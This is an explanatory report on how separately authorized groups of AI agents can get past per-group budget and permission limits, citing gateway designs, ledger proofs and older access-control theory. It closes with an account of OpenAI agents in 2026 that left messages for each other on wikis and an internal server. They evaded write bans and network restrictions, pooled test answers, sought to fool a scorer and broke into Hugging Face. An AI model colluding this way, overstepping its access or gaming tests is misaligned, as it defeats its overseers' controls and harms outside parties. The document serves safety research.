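# Coordination between separately authorized groups of AI agents that escapes limits set on each group

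## How limits on a tree of agents work, and what they leave out

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool, reads the result and plans again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by this loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for Australia's AI Safety Institute, and class a system without it as a prompt or a fixed workflow. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions (a payment, a database change, a web search) and returns the results to the model. Many copies of one design can run at once, and each running copy, or instance, counts as a separate agent.

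An agent's principal is the person or organization that grants its authority and for whom it acts. For example, an office manager who tells an agent to buy equipment, and gives it $500 and a login to a supplier's shop, is that agent's principal. The agent can hand parts of the job to other agents, called sub-agents, and in many systems the sub-agents can do the same. The agent at the top and every agent that received authority from it, directly or through others, form a delegation tree.

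Such trees are now common. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, a guide to its hosted agents, recommends sub-agents for work that can run in parallel, for specialist jobs such as code review, and for hard subtasks that need a stronger model. The service allows one level of delegation and up to 25 sub-agent threads at a time. How much an agent delegates depends largely on the model. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, Claude Fable 5 created sub-agents in 89% of its runs, about 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in 12–13%. *APEX-Accounting* attributes the heavy delegation to model preference rather than to any gain in performance. An operator who starts one agent may therefore not know in advance how many will run.

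### Why the budget sits at the root

Avilla (2026) observes in *Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial, that an agent nobody is watching has no natural point at which it stops spending, so a coding agent can retry a flaky test until morning. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a research system spent eleven days in a loop, asking each other for clarification. The engineers found out from a $47,000 bill. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026.

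An operator may want to cap more than money. Ye and Tan also list tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), calls to outside services, web searches and computing time. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give the examples of a procurement agent with $500, a research coordinator with 100 paid calls, and an agent that handles system failures and may make at most 20 changes to live systems. The cap on changes is mainly there to limit the damage if the agent goes wrong, rather than to control cost.

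The authority and budget that a principal gives to the top agent is the root grant. If the harness holds all the agents below to that budget together, it works as a per-tree limit, a ceiling on what the whole delegation tree may spend or do. Ye and Tan state the rule that makes this possible, which they call conservation. Write R for the parent's budget in some resource and R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ for the budgets it gives to its k sub-agents. Then, for every resource separately,

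R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ ≤ R.

If every parent in the tree obeys this, the amounts at the bottom can't add up to more than the amount at the top, however many levels are in between.

The top agent starts with the office manager's $500 and keeps $60 in reserve (Ye and Tan suggest 10–15% for overheads and surprises). It gives $240 to a sub-agent that buys screens and $200 to one that buys furniture. The screen agent keeps $20 and splits the rest between two sub-agents, $120 for displays and $100 for cables and mounts. The five agents now hold $60, $200, $20, $120 and $100, which adds up to $500. If the display agent finishes after spending $90, its unused $30 goes back for others to use, and the total of spent and unspent money is still $500.

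Designs differ in how they track spending. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a software library for agents, deducts a sub-agent's allowance from the parent's balance at handover, so that the two cannot both spend it. *Agent libOS* (2026) charges each use to the acting process and all its ancestors, so when the display agent spends $90, the balances of the screen agent and the top agent also fall by $90 each. Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page for the company's agent software, describes one budget shared by all the agents in a run. Docker's reason is that separate allowances would let a run spend N times its cap by creating N sub-agents.

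Permissions need a different rule from money, because copying a permission does not use it up. The usual rule is attenuation, which means that delegated authority can stay equal or shrink at each step but never grow. For example, a top agent that may read one folder can let two sub-agents read it without increasing anyone's authority. But two sub-agents with the same narrow permission to pay may both spend the last dollar, as Zhu and Wang point out, so a tree needs attenuation for its permissions and conservation for its quantities. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for delegation, limits both along a chain of delegates. The scope of what an agent may do narrows at each step, and ceilings on such things as computing cost and irreversible effects can only decrease.

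These limits don't work if the model only reads its budget in the prompt, because models often overshoot tight budgets. They should be enforced at a gateway, a checkpoint outside the model that an agent's actions must pass through to take effect. Even then, an agent can overshoot, because nobody knows exactly how much a model call will use until it ends. Anthropic's *Session budgets*, which describes a dollar cap shared by all the threads of a session, warns that a session with a 50-cent cap can stop at 53 cents. When Ye and Tan ran three agents in sequence on 50 research topics, the amounts they allocated never broke the conservation rule, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against an allowance of 40,000 before the monitor halted it. Their "zero violations" refers to the allocations, not the spending. The overshoot in such cases is about one call per agent, which is much smaller than the overshoot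 possible with a second tree.

### A second tree beside the first

Suppose a second manager starts another agent with its own root grant of $500. The first tree (A) and the new one (B) both obey the conservation rule, but the sum in that rule covers only the agents below a single root. Cross-tree coordination occurs when agents in different trees adjust their actions to one another, by messages or by observation alone. The agents that do this form a coalition. Cross-tree coordination can get around a limit in at least three ways.

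A spending limit on each tree does not limit their combined total. Say the managers work for the same firm, and the firm wants a human signature once its orders from any one supplier pass $800 in a day. Tree A orders $450 of equipment, and tree B orders $400 from the same shop that day. The firm has now ordered $850 without a signature, because each tree stops at $500 and neither could reach $800 alone.

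Smaller grants do not fix this. If the threshold is T and each tree has a grant of G, a coalition of more than T/G trees can pass the threshold. Cutting every grant to $300 therefore only raises the number of trees needed from two to three. To guarantee that n trees together stay within $800, the firm has to give each one no more than $800/n, which is $400 for two trees and $80 for ten. The firm would have to know n beforehand, and if it set grants for ten trees, a tree working honestly on its own would get a tenth of what the rule was meant to allow.

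**Combining permissions.** Suppose tree A may read 200 confidential files but send no messages, and tree B may send 20 messages but read no confidential files. A leak requires reading at least one confidential file and sending at least one message. Neither tree is allowed to do both, but the two together have both permissions.

Security engineers know that steps within a single system can combine to leak private data. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes a harness from Amazon, adopts the rule that no process able to read private data may also send it. A step that opens private source code has no network access, and neither does any later step of the same plan. This protects against leaks through a chain of steps within the plan, but the rule doesn't cover an agent under someone else's harness that receives a file's contents through a shared folder. The agent that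 sends the data out need not be cooperating knowingly. Reid and colleagues include the "confused deputy" in their list of failure modes, in which an agent without a permission persuades one that has it to act on its behalf.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes how an operator can check for this risk. The check uses a graph of which agents can influence which others, and flags a group if one member can influence another and their separately assigned permissions combine into something dangerous. It is based on what the agents could do, so it doesn't require evidence that they have done it. But it requires the whole graph, and an operator who can list only the agents in tree A can't include the links from A to tree B.

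**Trading allowances**

Two trees, A and B, are each allowed $500 and 20 database writes. Tree A's task turns out to need little money and many writes, while tree B's needs the reverse.

| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | $500, 20 writes | $500, 20 writes |
| What its own task needs | $300, 35 writes | $700, 5 writes |
| What its agents spend after a trade | $500, 20 writes | $500, 20 writes |

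Neither task can finish within its own grant, so A's agents pay $200 of B's costs, and B's agents make 15 writes for A. Both tasks get done, and both ledgers end exactly at their limits. But A's job took 35 writes, though A's principal had capped it at 20, and B's job cost $700, though B's principal had capped it at $500.

Zhu and Wang bar this sort of exchange within one grant by not letting a dollar substitute for another resource unless a separately authorized contract allows it. But the two trees here have swapped $200 for 15 writes without any conversion in either tree's accounts. A strict design could still make the trade harder. Zhu and Wang also attach a purpose and an audience to each budget, and a gateway that could identify whose purpose a purchase served would block A from paying for B's screens. That would be difficult to identify, because a gateway typically receives only a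 request for a screen and a delivery address.

All three cases follow from the same arithmetic. Let B now stand for a whole list of limits (dollars, writes, calls and so on), and let n trees each have that list. If every tree keeps to its limits, the total is at most nB. Conversely, any total up to nB can be split into n shares that each fit within B, and each gateway will allow its own share. So even when every per-tree limit works perfectly, together they limit the coalition only to nB. Where the grants differ, as with the files and the mail, the bound is their sum. To use this combined allowance, the agents need work that can be divided and some way of fitting their shares together. For example, two agents with $500 each can't buy a single $800 machine that comes on one invoice unless one can pass money to the other.

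Docker's "cap times N" problem recurs one level up, across sessions. The shared pot prevents the multiplication within a session, but each new session starts with a fresh budget. Anthropic likewise copies the cap on a deployment (a standing set-up that starts sessions) onto each session it starts, and says that the cap bounds each run separately, not the cumulative spend. With the $20 cap in Anthropic's sample code, a deployment that runs every night could spend about $600 in thirty days. In *AESP*, a payment protocol for agents (Wang, 2026), every payment by a sub-agent also comes out of its parent's budget, so a tree can never spend more than its root allows. But Wang writes that catching collusion between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent would take a separate layer that monitors activity across agents, which is outside the protocol's scope.

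### Who stands behind the trees

How hard it is to bound the total depends mostly on whose trees they are and how their agents affect one another.

The easiest case, at least in theory, is one principal behind several trees. That principal has authority over all the ledgers and can use aggregation, which means adding up the activity of several accounts or trees and testing the total against one limit. For example, Anthropic's gateway for companies lets an administrator cap each contractor at, say, $100 a day, and the cap covers every session that person starts. The principal still has to know what to add up, which may be more than money. Common ownership also doesn't guarantee that anyone is adding it up, as OpenAI found in mid-2026 when agents it had isolated from one another pooled their work. If the limit belongs to an outsider, such as a shop that rations a scarce part to one per customer,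 the outsider must first find out that the trees share a principal. Hiding this is an old trick called the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many.

When the trees belong to different principals and their agents communicate, no principal has authority over the others' agents. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for such settings, defines them this way. Each organization keeps its own logs and may have its own safety rules and its own reasons to misreport. The parties then have to resolve conflicts by mutual agreement, under a policy they settled beforehand, or through an arbiter they all accept. If the agents meet on a shared platform, its operator may be able to impose common rules and keep common records. On the open internet, there may be no one who can do this. In either case, the agents exchanged messages that an investigator could look for.

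Agents of different principals may also coordinate tacitly, by observing and responding to each other's actions. For example, two sellers' agents can each read the other's posted prices and respond to them. The agents exchange no messages and make no agreement, so a log of their communications would be empty.

The three ways around a limit need different amounts of contact. Quantities can add up with no contact, or after one agent notices that stock is running low and buys more. Combining permissions requires a channel that can carry the file, but a shared folder is enough. Trading allowances requires some assurance that the other side will deliver its part, so it probably needs messages or at least repeated dealings. Monitoring messages therefore helps most against trades and leaks, and least against quantities that add up.

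People want much of this coordination. They split a job among agents to finish it sooner, and nobody would want to forbid two employees' agents from agreeing on a meeting time. *MPAC* exists because agents from different organizations will also have good reasons to work together. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of firms, found in mid-2026 that companies still rarely connected their agents to one another on purpose, but that agents working for different employees could already interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

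Collusion is coordination that serves its members against the interest or intent of those who set the rules or the task. Whether a given case counts depends on what the limit was for. If the first manager set the $500 limit only to protect one department's budget, it does not matter to that manager if tree B spends another $500 elsewhere. The firm's $800 rule is meant to limit the total, so two orders that add up to $850 defeat it, even if both agents did what their managers asked and neither was trying to avoid a signature. The trade of allowances is less clear-cut. Tree A's principal may be glad that the job got done. But if the cap of 20 writes was there to limit the harm a faulty agent could do to the database, 35 writes is what the cap was supposed to prevent.

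## Two authorization designs whose proofs cover one grant

The example of the two trees assumed that each tree's limit holds even when an agent is faulty or an attacker controls it. Two designs from 2026 come with proofs of this. The Agentic Principal Chain, which independent researcher Xabier Muruaga describes in *Bounded Agents* (August 2026), restricts what the agents in a tree may do and which actions they may combine. Zhu and Wang's protocol keeps a tree's spending within its root grant even when messages get lost and machines crash. Each proof covers a single grant, and its assumptions show what happens when there are two.

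### The Agentic Principal Chain

Muruaga starts from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. The hidden text may lead an agent to email out confidential files, but only if the agent has an email tool. The design therefore assumes the model may already be under an attacker's control and puts every check at the gateway.

Work is divided into sessions. When a session starts, the gateway signs a record of what the human has authorized, and it consults this record before every action. The core of the record is a scope made up of four lists:

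S = (R, A, D, X).

R lists the resources that an agent may touch, A the types of action it may take (reading, writing, sending and so on) and D the classes of data it may handle. X lists pairs of action types that must not both occur in the session. When an agent delegates, the gateway combines the agent's own scope with the scope that goes with the sub-agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

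The sub-agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but all the prohibitions from both. For example, a top agent may read, write and send, but may not combine reading with sending. It delegates to a sub-agent whose scope allows reading, writing and deleting, but not reading together with deleting. The sub-agent may read and write, and both bans apply to it.

The session also has six ceilings, which the agents cannot negotiate. They limit the depth of delegation, the cumulative "blast radius" (a measure of possible damage), the number of irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the combining of actions across domains, and computing cost.

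Muruaga proves that the damage within an agent's reach can't grow down the chain. The operator gives every resource r a damage score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. Write β(i) for the ceiling on agent i and u(i) for the amount already used up when the agent acts. The agent's reach is then the set

BR(i) = { r in R(i) : blast(r) ≤ β(i) − u(i) },

which contains the resources in its scope whose score still fits under the ceiling. The theorem is that BR(i) ⊆ BR(i−1), where agent i−1 is the one that delegated to agent i. Every resource in the sub-agent's scope is in its parent's scope too. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and the parent's consumption counts against it from the start, so it has no more room left. Anything within the sub-agent's reach was therefore within the parent's, and the same argument applies at every level below.

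For example, an agent with a ceiling of 1.0 that has used 0.4 has 0.6 left. Neither this agent nor any agent it delegates to can now reach a live database with a score of 0.8. The agent can reach a mailing list with a score of 0.5, but a sub-agent can reach it only if its own ceiling is at least 0.9. An attacker who takes over an agent deep in the tree can reach only what that agent could. However, every step of the proof compares an agent with its own parent, so the theorem doesn't cover what an agent under another root can reach.

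To enforce the ban on combinations, the gateway records which types of action the session has already used and refuses any action that would complete a pair in X. Muruaga proves that this blocks every outcome the operator wants to prevent, provided that X contains, for each outcome, a pair of action types that the outcome requires. By the time a sub-agent attempts the second action of the pair, the gateway has the first on record, so it refuses the second. The gateway has to decide on actions one at a time, because otherwise two sub-agents could each attempt one action of a pair at the same moment and both pass the check. X also has to stay fixed during the session.

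Some attacks avoid every banned pair of actions by adding a step. For example, an agent can read a file, write its contents somewhere harmless and then send them to a colleague inside the company. The design can also ban longer ordered sequences to block these attacks. All the agents in the session share one history, so the top agent can't evade a ban by having one sub-agent do the reading and another do the sending. Ordinary permissions don't provide this protection because a system checks them one action at a time.

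### The attack that got through

Muruaga evaluated the design on 3,154 instances. Most came from InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo, which are public benchmarks of attacks on agents.

| Test | Instances | Result with the design in place |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chains of 2–8 steps | 99 | All decisions as expected |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | Data theft fell from 100% to 0%, other direct harm from 100% to 60.4% |
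| Agent Security Bench | 400 | Disruptive attacks fell from 100% to 0%, stealthy ones from 100% to 30% |
| AgentDojo, compromised model | 609 | Leaks fell from 75–100% to 0%, destruction from 38.6% to 4.0%, manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks | 949 | Completion fell by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approvals, 13.9 without |
| Muruaga's own attacks | 43 | 23 of the 24 harmful variants blocked |

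In the tests with a compromised model, Muruaga inserted the benchmark's attack directly after the agent's first legitimate step, so the results do not depend on whether a particular model would have been fooled. The zero success rates show that the gateway enforces its list of banned combinations, but they depend on what the list contains. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the data thefts in InjecAgent succeeded. The direct harm that remained came from single actions within the agent's scope, which a ban on combinations can't catch. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and nobody outside the project designed the adaptive attacks.

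The gateway let through only one harmful variant, session splitting, in which the attacker reads the data in one session and sends it in another. Each session has its own history, so neither history contains a banned pair and the gateway admits both actions. Muruaga reports this as a consequence of the design, and the threat model assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions. If an attacker compromises two or more of the agents, both theorems still hold within each session, but what Muruaga calls "the cross-session coordination problem" remains. Solving it would require a record of past actions that outlives the session, which Muruaga leaves to future work.

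A ban on combining reading and sending fails here even if both sessions' grants include it. If each grant allows the two actions separately, an agent in one session can read a file and an agent in the other can send its contents, and neither breaks its own grant's rule. When Muruaga tried to reuse an approval from one session in another, the gateway refused. The design therefore stops authority from crossing between sessions, but file contents can still cross.

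Muruaga's gateway also logs every action before it takes effect. If both sessions ran behind the same company's gateway, its log would contain both the read and the send, and an investigator could connect them afterwards. If the sessions ran behind different companies' gateways, each log would contain only one of the two actions, which would look unremarkable on its own.

### Keeping count when messages get lost

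Zhu and Wang show that a system can obey the conservation rule for budgets at every step and still overspend. Suppose a root grant allows two payments, and the top agent allots one to each of two workers.

1. Worker 2 makes its payment.
2. Worker 1 sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. After a timeout, the controlling program declares worker 1 dead and refunds its payment to the top agent.
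4. Worker 2 receives the refunded payment and spends it.
5. Worker 1's original payment, which was only slow, goes through.

Three payments have now gone through under a grant that allows two, although the allocations never added up to more than two. A longer timeout would not solve this, because without a reply the controller cannot distinguish a failed payment from a successful one whose reply was lost.

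Zhu and Wang's remedy is to treat a budget as a set of separate units, called credits, each of which has exactly one owner. Delegation moves a credit and never copies it. At any moment every credit is in one of six states, which gives the ledger equation:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

Credits in transit are moving from one agent's store to another's. Reserved credits are set aside for a payment that has not gone out yet. They move to quarantine when the payment may have gone out but nobody knows the result. Committed credits are spent, and forfeited credits are written off because nobody could establish what happened. For instance, a $500 grant might have $300 available, $50 in transit, $90 in quarantine and $60 committed.

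The $90 can become available again in only two ways. The gateway can supply an authenticated receipt that shows the actual charge, in which case any remainder goes back. Or it can prove that the payment never happened and block it from happening later. A timeout does not release the money. In the example with two workers, worker 1's credit would have stayed in quarantine, and worker 2 would have had nothing more to spend. Zhu and Wang accept that some money may stay frozen forever.

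The proof tracks individual credits, all of which belong to the root at the start. Each permitted step moves a credit from one state to exactly one other in a single database transaction, and a repeated message changes nothing. Every credit is therefore always in exactly one state, and counting the credits gives the equation for each resource, even during a crash. To extend this from the ledger to real payments, Zhu and Wang must also assume that every payment goes through the gateway and that the gateway enforces a maximum charge. Their model checking and crash tests caught a deliberately broken version of the protocol that allowed refunds after a timeout.

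The equation holds for each root grant separately. An agent that collects work from several branches may merge their credits only if the credits come from the same root and don't overlap. This stops the agent from counting the same dollars twice. Messages, references and shared helpers don't increase what a branch may spend.

### One cap, two issuers

Zhu and Wang also prove that some caps can't hold without coordination. Suppose one unit of budget is left, not assigned to either of two branches, and the branches then lose contact. If either branch can approve a payment from its own records alone, the operator can't guarantee that only one payment will use the unit.

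While the branches are out of contact, no protocol can guarantee both that a lone request is approved and that the unit is spent only once. If only one branch receives a request, that branch must approve it. If both receive requests, each sees exactly what it would have seen had it been the only one, so both approve, and two payments use one unit. Randomness doesn't help, since some outcome of the coin flips still leads both to approve. To keep both branches working, the unit must be assigned to one of them before they lose contact. Otherwise a branch has to wait or refuse.

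This result is about branches of one grant that have lost contact. Any conclusion here about trees with different issuers is an inference from it that Zhu and Wang do not draw.

The firm's $800 rule can fail when different issuers authorize trees A and B. Each tree's gateway keeps its own ledger and can't read the other's, even when the network between them is working. When tree A asks to order $450 of equipment, its gateway has the same records whether tree B has spent nothing that day or $400. Under a per-tree limit, each gateway approves any order that its own tree's grant covers, so if tree B has spent $400, the two will approve $850 in total. To hold the total to $800, they need either shares fixed in advance or a common count that both check before approving an order.

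A shared budget is harder to enforce across two grants than within one, where the root issuer can divide it. Two issuers must either agree on shares or have them imposed by someone with authority over both, and whoever sets the shares has to know that both trees exist. Agents in the two trees can also communicate even though their ledgers can't exchange data, so a coalition could deliberately cause the double approval that results from unlucky timing in Zhu and Wang's proof.

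The inference applies only if a shared cap exists and each gateway must answer on its own. If the supplier keeps one running total for the firm and both gateways must check it, the cap can hold as long as they can reach the supplier.

### Older results on conspiracy and joined systems

Computer scientists studied related problems decades before AI agents existed. In *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Snyder (1980) asked how many users have to cooperate before one of them can acquire a right it lacks. The take-grant model is a graph of who holds which rights over what. Subjects, such as users and running programs, can act, while objects, such as files, can't. If x has a "take" right over y, x can copy any right that y holds. If x has a "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x holds. Subjects can also create new subjects and objects, and delete rights.

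Suppose an archive holds the right to read a confidential file. An agent in tree A can take rights from the archive and grant rights to a shared folder, and an agent in tree B can take rights from that folder. Tree A's agent takes the right to read the file and grants it to the folder, and tree B's agent then takes it from the folder. Both agents had to act, so Snyder would count two conspirators.

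For larger systems, Snyder first works out each subject's "access set", which is roughly everything it can take from or grant to by itself. A second graph, the conspiracy graph, links two subjects if their access sets overlap at a point where one can leave a right and the other can collect it. Snyder proves that the smallest possible conspiracy has as many subjects as the shortest path in this graph between a subject that can take the right from a holder and one that can deliver it to the recipient.

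Some of the participants may be innocent. Snyder defines theft as the case where no original owner of the right grants it away, but notes that an owner might still be duped into helping in some other way. Snyder also left open how to tell afterwards who had taken part, since conspirators can delete the rights they used. Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, later used counts of this kind to narrow the set of people who could have been involved in a theft of information, though this doesn't identify who did it. Both methods start from the whole graph, and the part that belongs to tree A shows only an agent that can put things in a folder.

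The folder example depends on the transfer of a right, but real leaks often don't. Bishop and Snyder (1979) pointed out in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* that a user who can't get the right to read a file may still get the information in it, usually by receiving a copy with other people's help. They call this a de facto transfer, as opposed to a de jure transfer, in which the user acquires the right itself.

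The proxy argument is that if two agents can communicate and only one is allowed to read a file, that agent can read it for the other and report what it found. Similarly, an agent that is allowed to send email can send it for one that isn't. Attenuation can't prevent this because neither agent delegates any authority, so a gateway has no delegation to refuse.

The argument is strongest where nobody controls who can communicate with whom. Much of the debate concerns capability systems, in which a program needs an unforgeable token for each resource it uses. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, reject the common belief that such systems cannot confine authority. According to a 2016 summary of that paper, confinement fails when subjects can both create new subjects and pass authority to subjects they don't already have access to. Agents create sub-agents all the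 time, so confining them depends on whether somebody controls the channels. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, add that the supposed proofs that confinement is impossible considered only the graph of access rights. A program that sits between two parties and forwards only some requests can limit authority more than the access rights alone do.

An operator that runs all the agents in its own closed environment may be able to stop proxying. This is much harder for two firms whose agents both have web access, because neither firm can close every channel between the agents.

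In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, Gong and Qian (1993) studied what happens when an administrator deliberately connects systems that are each secure. They required that every access a system allowed before the connection stay possible (autonomy) and every access it forbade stay impossible, even indirectly (security).

Their example is a merger. In a research organization, Alice may read Bob's files, but Bob may not read hers. In the corporation that buys it, Diana may read the files of her boss, Charles. After the merger, Charles gets access to Alice's files, which seems natural, and Bob gets access to Diana's. Bob can now reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles. Neither organization changed its rules, and either new permission would have been safe without the other.

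A program with all the access lists can easily find such a violation. It works out who can reach whom in the combined system and compares this with what each system allowed before, in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of people and files. Repairing the violation while keeping as many of the new links as possible is much harder. This problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. An administrator can always allow none of the links, or add them one at a time and test each, but may end up with far fewer than the best solution would keep. However, Gong and Qian prove that a large secure system can be built step by step from smaller secure combinations.

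Each of those steps still requires someone who can see both systems being joined. In the merger, an administrator also chose the links. Agents that can message each other or write to shared documents create links as they work, so a test run before they start may soon be out of date.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) describe a modern version of the problem in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. A bank has an advisory agent and a trading agent, with an information barrier meant to separate them. The advisory agent looks at data on a pending deal, then delegates a task to the trading agent. The reply may contain information related to the deal, which the advisory agent then holds alongside the restricted data. Neither agent has broken its own rules. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that the bank can detect the breach only if it sees what both agents did, so its checks must cover the whole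 organization. They propose, but have not tested, a policy engine that considers the state of the organization as well as the agent's past steps. Such an engine would not cover agents outside the bank.

### Why one tree's records are not enough

A check confined to tree A allows or blocks an agent's proposed action based only on that action and the record of what tree A's agents have done. Suppose an agent in tree A reads a confidential report and saves a summary in a shared folder because its manager asked for one. In one case, nobody else opens the folder. In another, an agent in tree B is waiting for the summary and mails it to a competitor. Tree A's record is the same in both cases until the summary is saved, so the check must give the same answer in both, however complex the rule is and however far back the record goes. Zhu and Wang's proof about the last unit of budget relies on the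 same point.

Sometimes coordination does leave a trace in tree A. Its agents might exchange odd messages with an unfamiliar party, or buy something their task doesn't call for. The Agentic Principal Chain's "intent" check compares each action with the task the human declared at the start, and would catch some of these cases. But of the 18 attacks that succeeded against a compromised model in Muruaga's AgentDojo tests, 14 got through because the type of action matched the task. Even a perfect intent check would pass an agent that contributes to a coalition only by doing its own job.

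An operator that doesn't know which agents belong to a coalition can still prevent some harm by treating every agent as a possible member. It could forbid any session that has read confidential data from writing anywhere outsiders can read. This would stop the leak regardless of who was meant to receive the data, but it would also stop the honest agent from filing its summary. For spending, there may be no channel to close, and tree A's gateway, acting alone, can only give its own agents less to spend.

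## Isolated OpenAI agents that pooled their work, May to July 2026

The second delegation tree has been hypothetical so far, but OpenAI had more than a thousand real ones in mid-2026. Each was a separately launched run with its own task and its own budget of time or computing, so it amounted to a delegation tree with one agent in it. OpenAI was the principal behind every run and meant to keep them apart, but agents in different runs found ways to leave each other messages. They shared answers, divided up work and ended up attacking another company.

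There were two main groups of agents, probably separate. One wrote on public wikis, mostly in May and June. The other used a server inside OpenAI and in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Answers on a dormant wiki

Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers revealed the wiki group on September 4, 2026, in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki. They found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The posts carried about 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents chose their own names, so the number of agents may differ.

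The agents were working on timed look-up tasks, usually with five questions in a row. In one example, they had almost 16 minutes for the first question, followed by a break of about 43 minutes. The later questions came without warning and had short time limits, in some cases 65 seconds. An agent working alone could use the break to prepare, but it had to guess what the questions would be. On the wiki, it could ask for answers or find those other agents had left.

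OpenAI had limited how long each agent could spend on a question and had allowed the agents to read the web but not write to it. The agents got around the ban on writing. The time limit may have worked in every run, but it didn't include the time another agent had already spent on the same question.

The first successful posts, on May 24, were lists of useful links. Activity jumped on June 16, and the agents began to address each other directly. On June 19 one of them noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name started with ZZZ. The next day an agent posted a way around one of OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another wrote that it had worked.

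The researchers can't tell from the posts how much any of this helped, because they had neither the agents' scores nor their reasoning. They also don't know whether the tasks were part of training or testing. The count of 18,000 is probably too low for the whole group. Fortune (2026) reported that other researchers had traced the group to text-sharing sites, where agents had exchanged more than 100 messages about one task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Volunteers kept finding more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

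In the wiki's records, visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appear on June 21. The agents, which had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days, abruptly stopped on June 22, apart from some edits on July 1 and 2. The researchers infer that OpenAI had noticed and stepped in. OpenAI did not comment publicly until September 5, when it acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards, as Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) recounts. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company explained that it had considered the episode similar to misbehavior it had already disclosed.

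### A message board inside OpenAI

The other group also began with small requests. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note on a server that many runs used to install software: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's technical report describes how other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own. In early July the agents used the server so heavily that it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its evaluations on July 7, but the agents had a new message board by the next day.

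*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the following days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

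The agents were all taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. Some of these tasks are impossible, which the test's designers did not intend. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

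Within hours the group had a way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. But the agents had read the paper about ExploitGym, and believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, where many agents hoped to find information about the scorer. One agent posted working login credentials for the site on July 10, and agents broke in the next day. By that afternoon, about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

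### How the agents divided the work

About half of the messages and files that Wijk and colleagues could classify offered information or ideas, and a quarter were questions or requests. Only one in twenty was about coordination in a narrow sense, such as claiming a job or telling others to wait. Agents often posted findings they no longer needed themselves. Some discovered that they had the same task as another agent and formed teams of "exact duplicates".

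In one such pair, a new agent introduced itself to the founder about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as the founder and far more budget left. The founder decided that the newcomer could "take over research" and sent it a file of its own findings. The newcomer became the group's main coordinator in its first days.

The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and fell to about 5% by July 11, when others were directing the attack. The recipients often passed on parts of their work. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received at least one that came from the coordinator, directly or through others. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to almost half.

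These assignments carried no authority or budget, although they would look like a delegation tree on a diagram. Each agent did the work on its own run's budget, so the coordinator got far more work done than its own budget allowed, without creating any sub-agents. Neither attenuation nor the conservation rule could have limited this, because they limit the authority and budget that a parent hands down, and the coordinator handed down only instructions.

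The agents came into conflict over shared tools and developed rules for using them. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to end an activity. An "owner" was responsible for a file or a project. In one team, only the owner was supposed to write a certain file to a shared store. When the file disappeared and the owner did not respond, a teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what agents had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

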